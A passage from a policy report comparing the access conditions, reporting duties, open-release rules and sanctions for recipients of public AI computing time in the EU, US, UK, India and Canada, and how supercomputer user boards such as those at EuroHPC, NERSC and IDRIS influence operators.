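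The EU's law on public access to documents applies to those that EuroHPC holds, so an outsider such as a journalist could also ask for a final report that EuroHPC had not published. Access is limited, though, because EuroHPC must protect sensitive information, and a company would no doubt object to the release of anything commercially useful.

### AI Gigafactories: who sets the terms

The largest AI Factories were planned with about 25,000 advanced processors each. An AI Gigafactory should eventually have at least 75,000, counted as H100 equivalents, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). Private consortia will build and run the sites. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) opened on 30 July 2026. The deadline for the larger class of site passed on 3 December, and bids for medium-sized sites are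 due by 4 February 2027, so there is still no record of how the rules for users work in practice.

The January 2026 amendment divides computing time according to who pays. The EU may contribute up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or guarantee to buy computing time of equivalent value. One or more participating states must at least match this. Together, the EU and the states would normally cover up to about a third of the equipment investment and receive computing time in proportion. The consortium pays the rest, including the running costs, and sells the remaining time.

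Each of these parties sets its own terms. The Governing Board decides for the EU's share, by a majority that must include the Commission, which therefore has a veto, and at least 55 per cent of the participating member states, representing 65 per cent of their population. National governments decide for their own share. EuroHPC JU told them in an FAQ published before the tender that it is up to each of them to "manage, allocate and use" the capacity they receive. The consortium decides for its customers, within limits that mostly concern security.

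A start-up that disliked the EU's conditions could ask its government for time on the same machine, or buy it. If the Governing Board required the release of weights and a national ministry did not, companies with valuable models would go to the ministry. The board cannot prevent this by itself, because the regulation gives it no power over the terms of the national share.

The regulation reserves no fixed percentage for public purposes. Within the EU's share, the board must keep some capacity for EU-funded research projects, but the regulation doesn't specify how much. Access is also free for public bodies, for certain industrial research projects, and for the private innovation of SMEs and "scale-ups", young companies that have already grown. Publicly funded computing time can therefore go to entirely private products. If one type of user gets far less time than its demand justifies, the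 board has to correct the imbalance. Universities can cite this rule if companies crowd them out.

Even the EU's share of one site would be large. If it received a full 17 per cent of 75,000 H100 equivalents, it would have 12,750. Running all year, they would supply about 112 million GPU-hours, enough for more than 1,100 allocations of the start-up's size. A project with sole use of them could pass 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold for the most advanced models, in about 23 days. Access conditions for the Gigafactories will therefore matter for safety in a way that those for an ordinary EuroHPC allocation do not.

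### Duties on Gigafactory users

Only one provision on the Gigafactories concerns what recipients produce. The EU may give free computing time to European projects, chosen through an open competition, that develop "open-frontier AI models". These models "shall be made widely available" to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. This legally binding requirement adds to the commons and goes further than anything in the 2021 regulation.

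The provision is also vague in ways a reluctant winner could exploit. It does not specify who must make the model available, or by when. Access through an API, which leaves the weights with the developer, might count as "widely available", although it is hard to reconcile with the word "open". The competition's rules can and should close these gaps before the winner has used its compute hours, most simply by setting a deadline for depositing the weights with the operator.

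The general open science duty may not apply to the Gigafactories. It covers the "supercomputers of the Joint Undertaking", and the 2021 regulation defines a EuroHPC supercomputer as one that EuroHPC owns or co-owns. If the EU pays towards the equipment, EuroHPC owns the corresponding part of it, and the duty arguably applies. If the EU only guarantees to buy computing time, EuroHPC owns none of it, and the Governing Board would probably have to write the duty into the access conditions. The second case is more likely, because the June 2026 presentation describes the contracts as purchases of computing time.

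The tender, as EuroHPC presented it to bidders that month, focuses much more on who the users are than on what they do. Users may come only from "like-minded" countries and must undergo rigorous security screening. High-risk users from elsewhere need EuroHPC's approval. Data must stay in the EU. The sites may handle dual-use work, which has both civilian and military applications, under stricter security. Large customers, such as international cloud companies, may keep operational control of the capacity they buy, but their end users are still subject to security checks.

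None of this would tell the public what a recipient had trained. The presentation was preliminary and had no legal force, but it clearly gives audits a low priority. It mentions "compliance audits" only as one of the extra services a site might offer its users, alongside specialised models and document processing.

The framework contracts would give the public buyers the right to "allocate, resell, sublicence or commercially redistribute" their computing time. A government could give hours to universities under strict conditions or sell them to companies without conditions. EuroHPC would pay the consortium each quarter for services already delivered, so it could withhold payment if the supplier fell short. A recipient of free hours faces no such pressure unless the user agreement includes a holdback.

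The model joint procurement agreement is unlikely to contain duties on users. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* dates the decision adopting it to 1 June 2026. EuroHPC told governments that the agreement's purpose is to regulate the joint purchase, while a separate hosting agreement with each consortium governs operations. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) explains that negotiators introduced the joint purchase to comply with the EU's financial rules. The parties to the agreement are EuroHPC and the participating states, so a clause about users would bind a start-up only if a public buyer repeated it in the start-up's own contract.

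The hosting agreement must set out detailed access conditions for the EU's users and require the operator to deliver a yearly audit report on the EU's computing time. The regulation does not require a similar report on the hours that the consortium sells. Each site will also have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that fund it. The consortium needs this body's approval for sensitive deals with foreign entities, changes of control and significant changes of strategic purpose. Users have no seat on the body, and its listed powers do not include approving individual projects.

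### What the texts leave open

The regulation and the 2024 call never define "results", though several duties depend on the word, so the start-up could report a table of test scores and disclose nothing about the model that produced them. Neither text requires a list of training data, a description of the model or a safety test. The AI Act will require some of this documentation if the start-up sells its model in Europe, but it requires no safety tests of a model that small.

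The call details do not cover what happens to the recipient after it has used its computing time. If another company buys the start-up a month after its last job, nothing in the call details obliges the buyer to honour the start-up's promise about military use. If the start-up closes, its lead researcher may still owe a report but no longer have access to the data needed to write it. In both cases EuroHPC would have to rely on goodwill, because it has already provided all the computing time.

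The 2024 call also fixes the total award at the start and requires only one report, due after the award ends, when EuroHPC has no computing time left to withhold. EuroHPC could change this without amending the regulation, because the regulation leaves the general access conditions to the Governing Board. For the start-up, the board could hold back the last 20,000 hours until it received a two-page interim report. For a project that used a Gigafactory for three weeks, the board would have far more reason to require safety tests before releasing the final days of computing time.

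## The rules as written: United States, United Kingdom, India and others

The American NAIRR pilot calls for short reports during and after a project, and its request for open results is more direct than EuroHPC's. These terms are not set by statute, so NSF and its partners can tighten or relax them from one call to the next. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that President Biden launched the pilot through an executive order, and that the pilot continued after President Trump revoked the order.

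### What the NAIRR pilot asks for

The pilot accepts universities, non-profit organisations, public agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. The hypothetical start-up that wants 100,000 GPU-hours would probably need such a grant to qualify. Its request would also be unusually large. Training slides titled *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) present a request for 50,000 GPU-hours as an excellent example. The largest H100-generation machine listed in the slides has 608 chips, and the start-up would need all of them for almost a week.

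At least two reviewers read each three-page proposal. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the chosen projects to machines, so the companies that lend computing time help decide who uses it. An applicant who wants only government machines can ask to stay hidden from those companies, as a start-up might well do if one of them is a competitor. Anyone who just wants to test a machine can fill in a short form and get an answer within two weeks.

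The reviewers consider how well a project fits the NAIRR Pilot's themes, whether it is ready and feasible, whether the team has the right experience, and how much computing time it needs. They have no separate criterion for misuse. The pilot has instead promoted safety through its choice of themes. The instructions for the first call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including work on testing models and defending them against attack. By September 2025 the themes still included interpretability, security and trust, but an earlier theme about training scholars in AI and its "responsible use" had become one about an "AI-savvy workforce". Favouring safety research probably produces more of it, but does not screen projects on other subjects for possible dangers.

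For projects of up to 12 months, Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists three reports that recipients owe: an update of two or three paragraphs after one month, another after six, and a three-page final report on completion. This schedule suits a group that works steadily through the year. The start-up, running 256 chips at once, would finish in just over 16 days, about two weeks before its first update was due. If the pilot instead required that update once half the hours had been used, the operator could still withhold the remaining computing time when it arrived.

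The instructions for the first call set no penalty for a missing report. NSF is stricter with its own cash grants. If a grant holder fails to file an annual report, final report or public summary, NSF delays further instalments and all pending proposals from the lead researchers. Extending this rule to computing time would cost very little, though it would mainly affect academics who expect to apply again.

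The duty to be open is clearer than in Europe, but it still has weak points. Teams must produce results that are "open and publishable", and the pilot expects them to publish and to make all project products public "to the extent possible". A model is plainly a product of the project that trains it, so the start-up could not easily argue that its weights fall outside the duty, as it could under EuroHPC's rules. But it could argue that releasing them is not possible because its investors object.

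The other weak point is an exception in the first call's instructions. Under it, a lead researcher who expects the work to produce commercially valuable intellectual property should make arrangements directly with a provider that can accommodate it. The actual duty may therefore depend on a private conversation with a cloud company that has no particular interest in the release of the start-up's model.

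The pilot's website lists each project's lead researcher, institution, title and abstract, and the resources it received. A journalist can use this to find out who got public compute and ask what came of it. The 2023 plan's registry would also have listed the promised deliverables and their due dates.

### Rules of the machines themselves

Many of the pilot's machines also belong to ACCESS, the programme that releases half of an allocation only after a progress report. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies to people with ACCESS allocations and is a good guide to what operators of American research machines expect. Users may work only on the approved project, must not share accounts or use the machines for financial gain, and must acknowledge the resources in their papers. The allocations are for "open research intended for publication".

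The lead researcher has to vet everyone on the project and make sure they follow the rules. ACCESS, the operator and the lead researcher can each suspend a user. The policy allows each person only one identity and lets ACCESS share logged information with cooperating organisations for accounting, monitoring and security. These two rules would make it easier to catch a project that split its work between two centres to avoid a review, provided somebody compared the records.

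Suspending a former user has little effect, and the ban on financial gain is also hard to apply after the project ends. If a start-up trains a model as open research and begins selling access to it a year later, it has profited from the model but made no commercial use of the machine itself.

### The Operations Center and the 2023 plan

NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run the Operations Center and set out its duties. The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the award, which Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts at $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The NAIRR Task Force had wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for its Operating Entity. The center begins with a smaller job, because the pilot's teams still handle allocations and user support, but its budget leaves little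 money for inspectors.

The User Committee has become a User Forum. The center decides how the forum will work at first, but must then let users elect a chair and board independent of the center. Under the 2023 plan, the operator or the federal office would have picked the committee's members. Elections make it harder for the center to fill the forum with users who favor it.

The forum has less influence than the committee would have had. Users will share good practice there and give feedback on their needs and the center's efficiency. The Task Force also wanted the operator to evaluate users' requests at least once a year, but NSF's solicitation does not require this. The center can therefore ignore the forum's requests, though an elected board could publish them with the date of each reply, which would make it more embarrassing for the center not to respond.

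The solicitation keeps little of the ethics plans. It does not require an ethics board, ethics reviews of projects or yearly training in privacy and civil rights. NSF "may" form an advisory board or pay for an outside evaluation of the whole programme, but does not have to. The center must set security requirements for users. These could keep out people with false identities or stolen passwords, but would not reveal that a legitimate user was building something harmful.

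NSF has given much more thought to how it will supervise the center. The center must submit a detailed plan after three months and updated performance measures after six. NSF will review the center's work after two years and use the result to decide how much support it gets for the rest of the award. The suggested measures include the number of users, the states they come from, patents, new companies, and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR.

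None of these measures would show whether recipients had met their duties. The pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with resources by September 2026, so the center could count how many finished projects had filed a final report and how many had released what they promised. A clerk could do the first count in a few days. NSF could ask for both counts when the updated measures are due, which is around March 2027 if the award began when San Diego announced it.

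The center's plan for taking over allocations would be due about six months later. That is the most natural time to change what recipients must do, because the center will have to decide how to receive applications and reports anyway.

### The CREATE AI Act

Congress has considered establishing the resource permanently in law. The CREATE AI Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 2385*, 2025) would restore some of the 2023 plan. As introduced, it would set up a process for reviewing applications and a process for auditing research done on the resource, covering privacy, ethics, safety, security and trustworthiness. A "significant percentage" of each year's computing time would go to projects that focus mainly on these subjects, which would also get priority when demand exceeded supply.

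The bill specifies the auditor only for audits involving federal statistical data, which the head of a federal statistical agency would complete. For other audits, the office in charge would choose the auditor, the frequency and the method. The bill also provides for confidential and anonymous reports of scientific integrity violations, including reports from the public. An operator that performs badly can lose its contract after a yearly assessment, but the bill's provisions on users set no penalty for a recipient that fails an audit.

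Advisory committees would include people from government, companies, universities and public interest groups. Some would no doubt be users, but the bill reserves no seats for users. It also exempts the committees from the federal law on advisory bodies, which normally requires open meetings and public records. NSF's elected forum is more independent and more representative, so Congress would do well to keep it if the bill passes.

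The bill has wide support but has moved slowly. Senators introduced their own version, *S. 4441* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in April. The House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0 that summer, with a substitute text that the committee describes as making conforming and technical changes. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House had not yet voted on any of the AI bills in the same package, and that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a combined vote in December.

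In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and have to be reintroduced. In the meantime Congress can fund the programme without settling its rules. A spending package included $30 million for the pilot, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

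### Publish for free or pay the full cost

The US Department of Energy offers two kinds of agreement to outside users of its research facilities, including its supercomputing centres. Access is free for users who intend to publish their results, while those who want to keep their results private sign a proprietary agreement and pay the full cost of their facility time. In return, they can protect their data and generally keep their inventions. The department has used this arrangement for decades, mostly for physical equipment such as X-ray sources.

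Under the second agreement, the proprietary one, users pay for their compute instead of having to publish. A start-up whose private model is worth $2 million would not release the weights in return for a $274,000 allocation, but under this agreement it can pay the $274,000 (taking the market price as a stand-in for the department's actual cost) and keep its model. The public recovers its money without getting the model, and nobody has to argue about what "results" means.

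Collecting a fee is also much easier than checking for a publication. The operator can refuse to run any jobs until the start-up pays. The operator doesn't need access to the start-up's servers or an expert to judge whether a paper describes the work properly. If the company is later sold or closes, the public has already received its return.

Free access is open to abuse because a start-up can declare that it intends to publish, use the hours and then publish nothing. The compliance condition applies here too, with the $274,000 fee as the cost of complying. If the only penalty is a late bill for the same amount, a start-up that cheats never pays more than an honest one, and on average pays less unless detection is certain. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $1,096,000, which few start-ups could pay. Charging a fee therefore solves the problem only for companies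 that have some other reason to declare their plans honestly.

A company that cares about secrecy risks losing control of its data under an agreement meant for open research, so its lawyers and investors will probably insist on a proprietary agreement. A proprietary agreement works best for an established manufacturer that knows from the start that it wants to keep the results to itself. A young AI company may not know whether its model is worth hiding until it has finished training.

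The operator could deal with this by charging an upfront fee to everyone who might want secrecy and refunding it when they publish. It would then not need to look for cheats. But many start-ups apply for public compute because they do not have $274,000. A smaller deposit of $54,800 would be more realistic and would give the same incentive as holding back the last 20,000 hours.

Payment is a poor substitute for access when the public needs the model itself. A government that funds a language model for a neglected language gains little from a refund if the developer keeps the model. Payment also cannot replace safety duties, since covering the full cost of a training run does not make a dangerous model safer. The CREATE AI Act instead allows a free tier followed by cost-based fees for additional resources. These fees would ration computing time, but paying them would not by itself give a user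 the right to secrecy.

The department's laboratories add their own rules. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) says that when a federal grant pays for the work, the grant's intellectual property terms also cover the computing time. Two groups using the same machine can therefore have different obligations to the public. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the computing centre, NCCS, has a policy that restricts use to the approved project and warns that misuse can bring civil and criminal penalties. Those penalties are severe enough to deter someone from selling access, but they concern use of the machine, so a researcher who never writes the promised paper has little reason to fear them.

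### State programmes

California has passed a law about public compute but has not yet written rules for recipients. SB 53, the AI safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. While the bill was pending, Nagar and Eaves pointed out that it only set up a body to study the idea.

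Of the consortium's 14 members, four would come from universities, other research institutions and national laboratories, three from labour organisations, and three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The other four would be technical experts. This gives workers and the public a stronger voice than any of the federal arrangements. Start-ups have no reserved seats, although the cluster is partly meant for them. The consortium dissolves once it has reported, so it cannot become a permanent user board.

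Its report is due to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and must cover the cost, possible funding sources, how to govern the cluster, and how to choose users and projects. Access conditions would fit under the last two topics. The provision, including the deadline, takes effect only if the state appropriates money for it, and it is unclear whether the state has done so.

Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions, already has a working machine in New York. *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* (Harrison) makes lead researchers responsible for everyone on their projects and requires them to hold a post at a member institution. AI research must meet that institution's ethical standards. A university can discipline a professor long after the computing time has run out, which gives Empire AI leverage that a programme for start-ups lacks. Relying on universities also means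 that the strictness of the rules depends partly on each university.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers and some companies free computing time. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes much of the government's research money, runs calls for access. As in the United States, applicants have to explain what they want to do and why they need the hours, and large requests get a fuller review than small ones.

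The best-developed duties come from UKRI's research grants. Grant holders must make their journal articles free to read on publication. UKRI has also long required them to report their outcomes every year, including papers, software, patents and new companies, and to keep reporting for some years after the money ends. It can withhold payments from researchers who fail to report, or bar them from new funding. This unusual continuing duty is valuable because a final report filed three months after a training run will miss a company founded a year later, which a yearly return should include.

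These duties were designed for grants of money, and they apply unevenly to users of public compute. A university group that uses Isambard-AI for a UKRI-funded project has to report on that project anyway. The start-up with 100,000 free hours and no grant has only the duties in its access agreement. UKRI has no payment to withhold from it, and a ban on new research grants may not matter to it. EuroHPC has the same gap.

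UKRI could close part of the gap by asking every recipient of a large allocation for the same yearly return, whether or not it has a grant. The start-up would need to file only one page a year for three years, stating whether the model is still in use, who owns it, whether anyone can download it, and whether it has caused a serious incident. A small refundable deposit could secure these returns better than a holdback, which would not work because the returns fall due after the hours have been used.

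### India

The IndiaAI Mission pays up to 40 per cent of the price for eligible users of its general scheme. At the October 2026 market price, its share of the start-up's bill would be about $110,000. (Indian prices differ, but the proportions matter more than the totals.)

The split limits what the government can ask for. The start-up would do better to rent the same hours without the subsidy if a duty cost it more than $110,000. A usage report or a list of training data costs far less than that. Releasing the weights of a commercially valuable model usually costs far more, and the general subsidy does not appear to require it.

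Developers chosen to build national foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, get more help and can owe more in return. The government's 2025 call for such projects allowed for both grants and support in exchange for equity. The exact obligations depend on each developer's agreement, so the fact that some have released models doesn't mean that all have a duty of open release.

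Equity has a great advantage over most access conditions because the government can receive its shares before the start-up uses any hours. Suppose it takes shares worth $110,000 in a company valued at $2 million, or 5.5 per cent. If another firm buys the company for $20 million, the government receives about $1.1 million, assuming no new investors have diluted its stake. It can collect this money without showing that anyone broke a promise. The sale of a start-up can leave a promise to publish unfulfilled, but it also allows the government to receive money for its shares.

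Shares in a failed company are worth nothing, and most young companies fail. A government with a stake also gains financially when the model stays closed, which may weaken its interest in open release. It could ask for both equity and open release, but that would lower the value of its own shares. Equity suits programmes meant to promote industrial growth much better than those meant to produce something everyone can use.

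In India, usage reports should be easier to get than promises about models. Private suppliers already measure hours of use for billing, and the government can ask for those records before it pays its share. To check compliance with the ban on resale, the government would also need to know who had used the accounts, but suppliers have little commercial reason to scrutinize paying customers.

### Canada

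The Digital Research Alliance of Canada requires users to renew their accounts every year. If access lapses, the operator keeps their data for one year and may then delete it permanently. ACCESS also asks users to accept its rules again every 12 months, but the Canadian terms differ in specifying what happens to the files.

A research group with years of results stored on the machine has good reason to renew, even if it has no jobs left to run. The operator could use the renewal to collect overdue reports. Deleting the data of a group that had failed to report would be unwise, since this could destroy the results the public had paid for and any evidence an auditor might need. Blocking new jobs while keeping the files readable would put pressure on the group without that damage.

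### The systems side by side

The duties listed for Britain come mainly from research grants, and several of the American entries are proposals or plans.

| System | Who is represented | Reporting | Audit | Release | Sanction on recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Providers help match projects to machines | Two short updates and a three-page final report | None in the first call | Results open; products public where possible | None stated for a missing report; machine operators can suspend users |
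| NAIRR Operations Center | Users, through an elected forum that advises | The center reports to NSF | NSF reviews the center after two years | No new duty | No new sanction |
| CREATE AI Act, as introduced | Government, companies, universities and public interest groups, all advisory | Yearly public report by the operator | Research audits, with the auditor mostly unnamed | Data commons, but no duty to contribute | None in the provisions on users |
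| US Department of Energy | Varies by facility | Varies; ALCF requires quarterly and final reports | Use must match the approved project | Publish, or pay the full cost | Suspension; civil and criminal penalties for misuse |
| CalCompute | Research institutions, labour, public interest groups and technical experts | Consortium reports to the legislature by 1 January 2027, if funded | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
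| United Kingdom | Varies by access route | Yearly outcomes from UKRI grant holders | Mainly spending of grants | Free access to articles from UKRI grants | UKRI can withhold grant payments or bar new funding |
| India | Government selects the developers of national models | Suppliers hold usage records; other duties depend on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | No apparent general duty; equity possible for national models | Depends on the agreement |
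| Canada | Not covered by the terms of use | Acknowledgement and reporting terms, with yearly account renewal | Not covered by the renewal rule | No duty attached to renewal | Loss of access without renewal; possible deletion of data after a year |

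## How user boards work in practice

NSF's elected User Forum is too new to judge, but several other supercomputing programmes have had user bodies for years. These bodies give advice but have no vote on access conditions, so their value depends on who receives the advice and whether that person has to answer it. One way to judge them is to look for operational changes at a centre that began with a user request.

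### EuroHPC's volunteers

EuroHPC set up its User Forum Coordination Group in 2024. The 14 founding members had volunteered after a user day in 2023, and in September 2024 they elected Chris Richardson of the University of Cambridge as chair. According to EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Coordination Group to strengthen ties between EuroHPC Users* (2024), the group would collect users' feedback, help with EuroHPC's events and organise a forum where users exchange advice. It reports to the Executive Director, who manages EuroHPC from day to day, but is not part of the formal governance structure.

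The group had ten members in November 2026, seven of them founders. One founding member came from Unbabel, a Portuguese translation company, but nobody on the current list works for a company. The members come from universities, public research bodies and a weather service. EuroHPC now offers start-ups free computing time through three access modes, so a growing type of user has no peers in the group.

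The Governing Board holds the power to decide. EuroHPC JU's page *Governing Board* lists strategic policy, funding and procurement as the board's responsibilities. The page credits the user group with "regular, constructive feedback" but names no decision that changed because of it.

In September 2026 the group held a 90-minute forum in Dublin. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC User Forum* (2026) lists ten speakers, including the chairs of two advisory groups and a member of the committee that helps allocate computing time. This benefits users, who could take complaints directly to people who advise on purchases and rank proposals. However, none of the speakers is listed as a member of the Governing Board.

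### Advisers with better access

EuroHPC's governance formally includes three advisory groups, which cover research, infrastructure and quantum technologies. Each has 12 members and 12 observers, who serve for two years. The members elect their own chairs, and EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the latest chairs in June. The groups advise the Governing Board directly, whereas the user group advises the Executive Director.

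Users share these groups with suppliers and operators. Under the rules in EuroHPC JU's *Research and Innovation Advisory Group (RIAG)*, EuroHPC's private members, which are three industry associations, can fill up to six of the research group's twelve seats. One of them, ETP4HPC, holds three seats and four observer posts, and ETP4HPC's *Call for candidates for the new RIAG* (2025) invited only the association's full member organisations to nominate candidates. A start-up that wants a say in Europe's research priorities would do better to join an industry association than to volunteer for the user group.

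The infrastructure group matters more to ordinary users because it advises on buying and running the machines. Its chair and both vice-chairs work for computing centres. Eight of the twelve members on an older list in EuroHPC JU's *Infrastructure Advisory Group (INFRAG)* came from computing centres or the national organisations behind them. These members know supercomputers well, but they have little reason to recommend rules that burden operators, such as a fixed deadline for answering users' complaints.

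The Access Resource Committee is the body closest to deciding who gets computing time, which is what most users care about. Its members are independent experts who help EuroHPC prepare calls, assign reviewers to applications, rank proposals and allocate the EU's share of the hours. The Governing Board still approves at least some of the results, as EuroHPC JU's list of decisions shows for the Extreme Scale call in April 2026.

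The committee's bureau has two seats for each of ten fields, including AI, industry and the public sector. In November 2026 both seats for the social sciences and humanities, a field that includes economics and linguistics, were vacant. A linguist who wanted to train a model for a minority language, or a sociologist who wanted to study the effects of such models, therefore had nobody from that field in the bureau, though other members of the committee may cover these subjects.

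Well-organised users don't rely on the user group. Particle physicists have discussed how to persuade EuroHPC to consider their needs when it plans new machines. Notes from WLCG, the collaboration that provides computing for the Large Hadron Collider, list several routes: national members of the Governing Board, regular meetings with the Commission, direct contact with senior officials, and then user groups. A start-up with 12 employees can hardly use any of these routes except user groups.

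People also move between the bodies. Sinéad Ryan, a physicist at Trinity College Dublin who now chairs the user group, previously chaired the infrastructure group. Marc Baaden, vice-chair of the Access Resource Committee, sat on the committee of an earlier European user forum in 2016. Users with long careers in supercomputing can therefore gain a good deal of influence, even though the user group itself has little.

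### PRACE's case for an independent forum

PRACE, an association of users and computing centres, thinks EuroHPC should not run its own user forum. In October 2024, the month the new group first met in person, PRACE's *Establishing an independent user forum for the European HPC ecosystem* (2024) argued that it is "almost impossible" for an organisation to get frank feedback from its own users while staying neutral. PRACE wanted the feedback to be collected by independent organisations that wrote their own rules and chose their own members. EuroHPC would recognise these organisations, help to fund them, record what they reported and draw up an action plan. PRACE preferred several organisations to one, so that large communities would not drown out small ones.

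The argument is plausible because users depend on the body they would be criticising. In the earlier example, the start-up values its chance of another allocation at $82,200. It has little reason to risk that by complaining publicly about a slow review, even if EuroHPC would never hold the complaint against it.

PRACE has an interest in the outcome, though. It describes itself as "perfectly placed" to collect the feedback and asks for funding for organisations that do so. It also may not be neutral, since it represents computing centres as well as users, and many complaints will be about the centres. It relies on its own experience of running a forum, but the paper gives no example of criticism that users withheld.

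That earlier forum had a broader membership than EuroHPC's group. According to slides from PRACE (2016), it included everyone who had used PRACE's resources in the previous five years. A committee drawn from these users replaced half its members every year and reported users' problems to PRACE. Its 2016 agenda included how reviewers handled applicants' replies to criticism and whether industrial projects should keep their data closed. Both subjects bear on access conditions, which suggests that users will discuss such matters if asked.

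EuroHPC's arrangement partly addresses PRACE's objection. The group's members elect their chair and moderate the forum, so EuroHPC staff do not control the discussion. But EuroHPC provides the group's email address, and discussions take place on Slack, where people usually post under their own names. The group's reports also go to the head of EuroHPC, which users may want to criticise.

PRACE is right that anonymity and a record of responses are needed, but neither requires a new network of paid organisations. EuroHPC could let users submit complaints anonymously through a third party. It could also publish a list of requests, with the date of each and its reply. The list would show whether the group had any influence, which is currently very hard to tell.

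### Elected committees

Elections should give user representatives more independence, but they work only if enough people stand and vote. IDRIS, one of France's three national computing centres, has a committee that ideally includes two elected members from each scientific discipline. In 2025, nine candidates stood for 19 seats. All nine won automatically under the committee's statutes, and two disciplines were left with no representative.

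The committee nevertheless provides the best example of a change that users requested and partly obtained. Researchers need security authorisation to use the French centres, and for years they had asked to make a single request valid at all three. The authorities accepted this in principle long ago but have only partly implemented it. A working group that includes a senior security official, the director of IDRIS and two user representatives is trying to complete the change. Users whose authorisation does not carry over automatically can contact the committee's chair.

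This modest improvement is useful because it reduces paperwork without weakening the security check. It also shows why such changes take so long. IDRIS could not make the change alone because two other centres and the security authorities were also involved. The committee's main achievement was probably bringing users together with the official responsible.

At CINES, another French centre, users elect representatives by discipline to three-year terms. CINES may ask them for technical advice before it replaces its supercomputer. This is the best time to ask, because a machine's design limits what users can do with it for years.

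American laboratories have user groups partly because of a federal requirement, quoted in Gerber's *Defining NUG* (2019), that a user facility support a formal organisation to represent its users. At NERSC, the US Department of Energy centre in California, everyone with a reviewed allocation and all active users on their projects belong to the user group automatically. NERSC's *NUG Charter* (2019) provides for an executive committee of 21 representatives, three from each of the department's six science programmes and three who represent users in general. They serve three-year terms, and about a third of the seats are up for election each year.

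NERSC consults the committee on batch settings (which determine whose jobs run first), disk quotas, services and training. Working groups give users more direct access. According to NERSC's *NUG Task Forces and Working Groups*, the committee's chair helps draft the specification for a new machine, and a user representative attends meetings of the committee that manages the queues. One working group also sends its recommendations to an outside advisory board and to the department's programme managers. NERSC cannot simply ignore these recommendations, because its funder also receives them.

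Participation is much weaker than the charter implies. In 2022 about 10 of the 22 members usually attended the monthly meeting, according to a talk by the committee's chair (Maris 2022, *Update on NUGEX activities and achievements*). So few people voted that candidates could win by asking their collaborators to vote for them. That year NERSC's staff chose the new members themselves from the nominations, considering each nominee's scientific field, experience and career path. This probably produced a better balance of members, but it also let the operator choose its own advisers.

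The voting rule makes low participation more serious. Under the charter, representatives who don't take part in a committee vote count as agreeing with the proposed change. If 10 of the 21 representatives responded and all 10 objected, the proposal would still pass because the other 11 would count as agreeing. The rule does limited harm here, since the charter's examples of matters that need a vote are changes to the charter and new permanent working groups, but it would be a bad rule for a board with real power over access.

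Maris describes the committee's work as including webinars, online discussion channels and special interest groups, but mentions no change to how NERSC ran its machines. He mentions user input on NERSC's next supercomputer only as an idea for the following year. The committee may well have influenced decisions in its monthly conversations with staff, but users who were not present would have no way of knowing.

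OLCF, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's supercomputing facility, has an elected user board. It replaced a council that the laboratory appointed, as OLCF's *Three members elected to first board member class* describes. Under the charter, laboratory employees whom OLCF funds may sit on the board but may not be chair or vice-chair. OLCF also keeps people in the user group for three years after their project ends, so a start-up that finished training in 16 days could still vote and stand for election long after it had used its hours. Other programmes should copy this rule because former users know what it is like to write the final report.

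Users of ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer, apply for vacancies on its advisory group instead of standing for election. EPSRC, the research council that funds the machine, expects representatives to serve normally for at least two years and requires them to keep confidential matters to themselves (*ARCHER2 User Advisory Group*, 2024). Confidentiality lets the operator show them plans and prices that it could not publish, but representatives then cannot ask other users about those plans.

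| Body | How members get seats | What it decides | Who receives its advice | Traceable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC User Forum Coordination Group | They volunteer | Its own chair and forum | Executive Director | None named |
| IDRIS User Committee | Election by discipline, unopposed in 2025 | Nothing binding on the centre | IDRIS | Single security request for three centres, partly in force |
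| NERSC executive committee | Election, but selection by staff in 2022 | Its own officers and working groups | NERSC, an advisory board and the Department of Energy | None in the chair's 2022 account |
| Oak Ridge user board | Election | Its own officers and working groups | OLCF | None named in its charter |

How a user board's members are chosen seems to matter less than the route their advice takes. The IDRIS committee's election was uncontested, yet the committee still obtained something by pressing one specific request for years. A funder that sets up a user board should therefore focus less on the voting system than on giving the board direct access to the funder and a right to written replies.

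### What users ask for

Surveys reach far more people than boards do. CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts the LUMI supercomputer, reports that it sent its 2025 survey to over 9,000 people. But the people who reply may not be typical, and the service provider usually runs the survey itself.

A 2023 survey by LUMI received just over a hundred replies, many from project leaders. Most respondents found it fairly easy to log in but complained about long queues. In another LUMI survey, a third of the respondents came from AI projects, although AI accounted for over half of the machine's use. According to LUMI, respondents to that survey regarded the support team and the documentation as key services. Project leaders may not be the best judges of this, since students and junior researchers submit the jobs in many groups.

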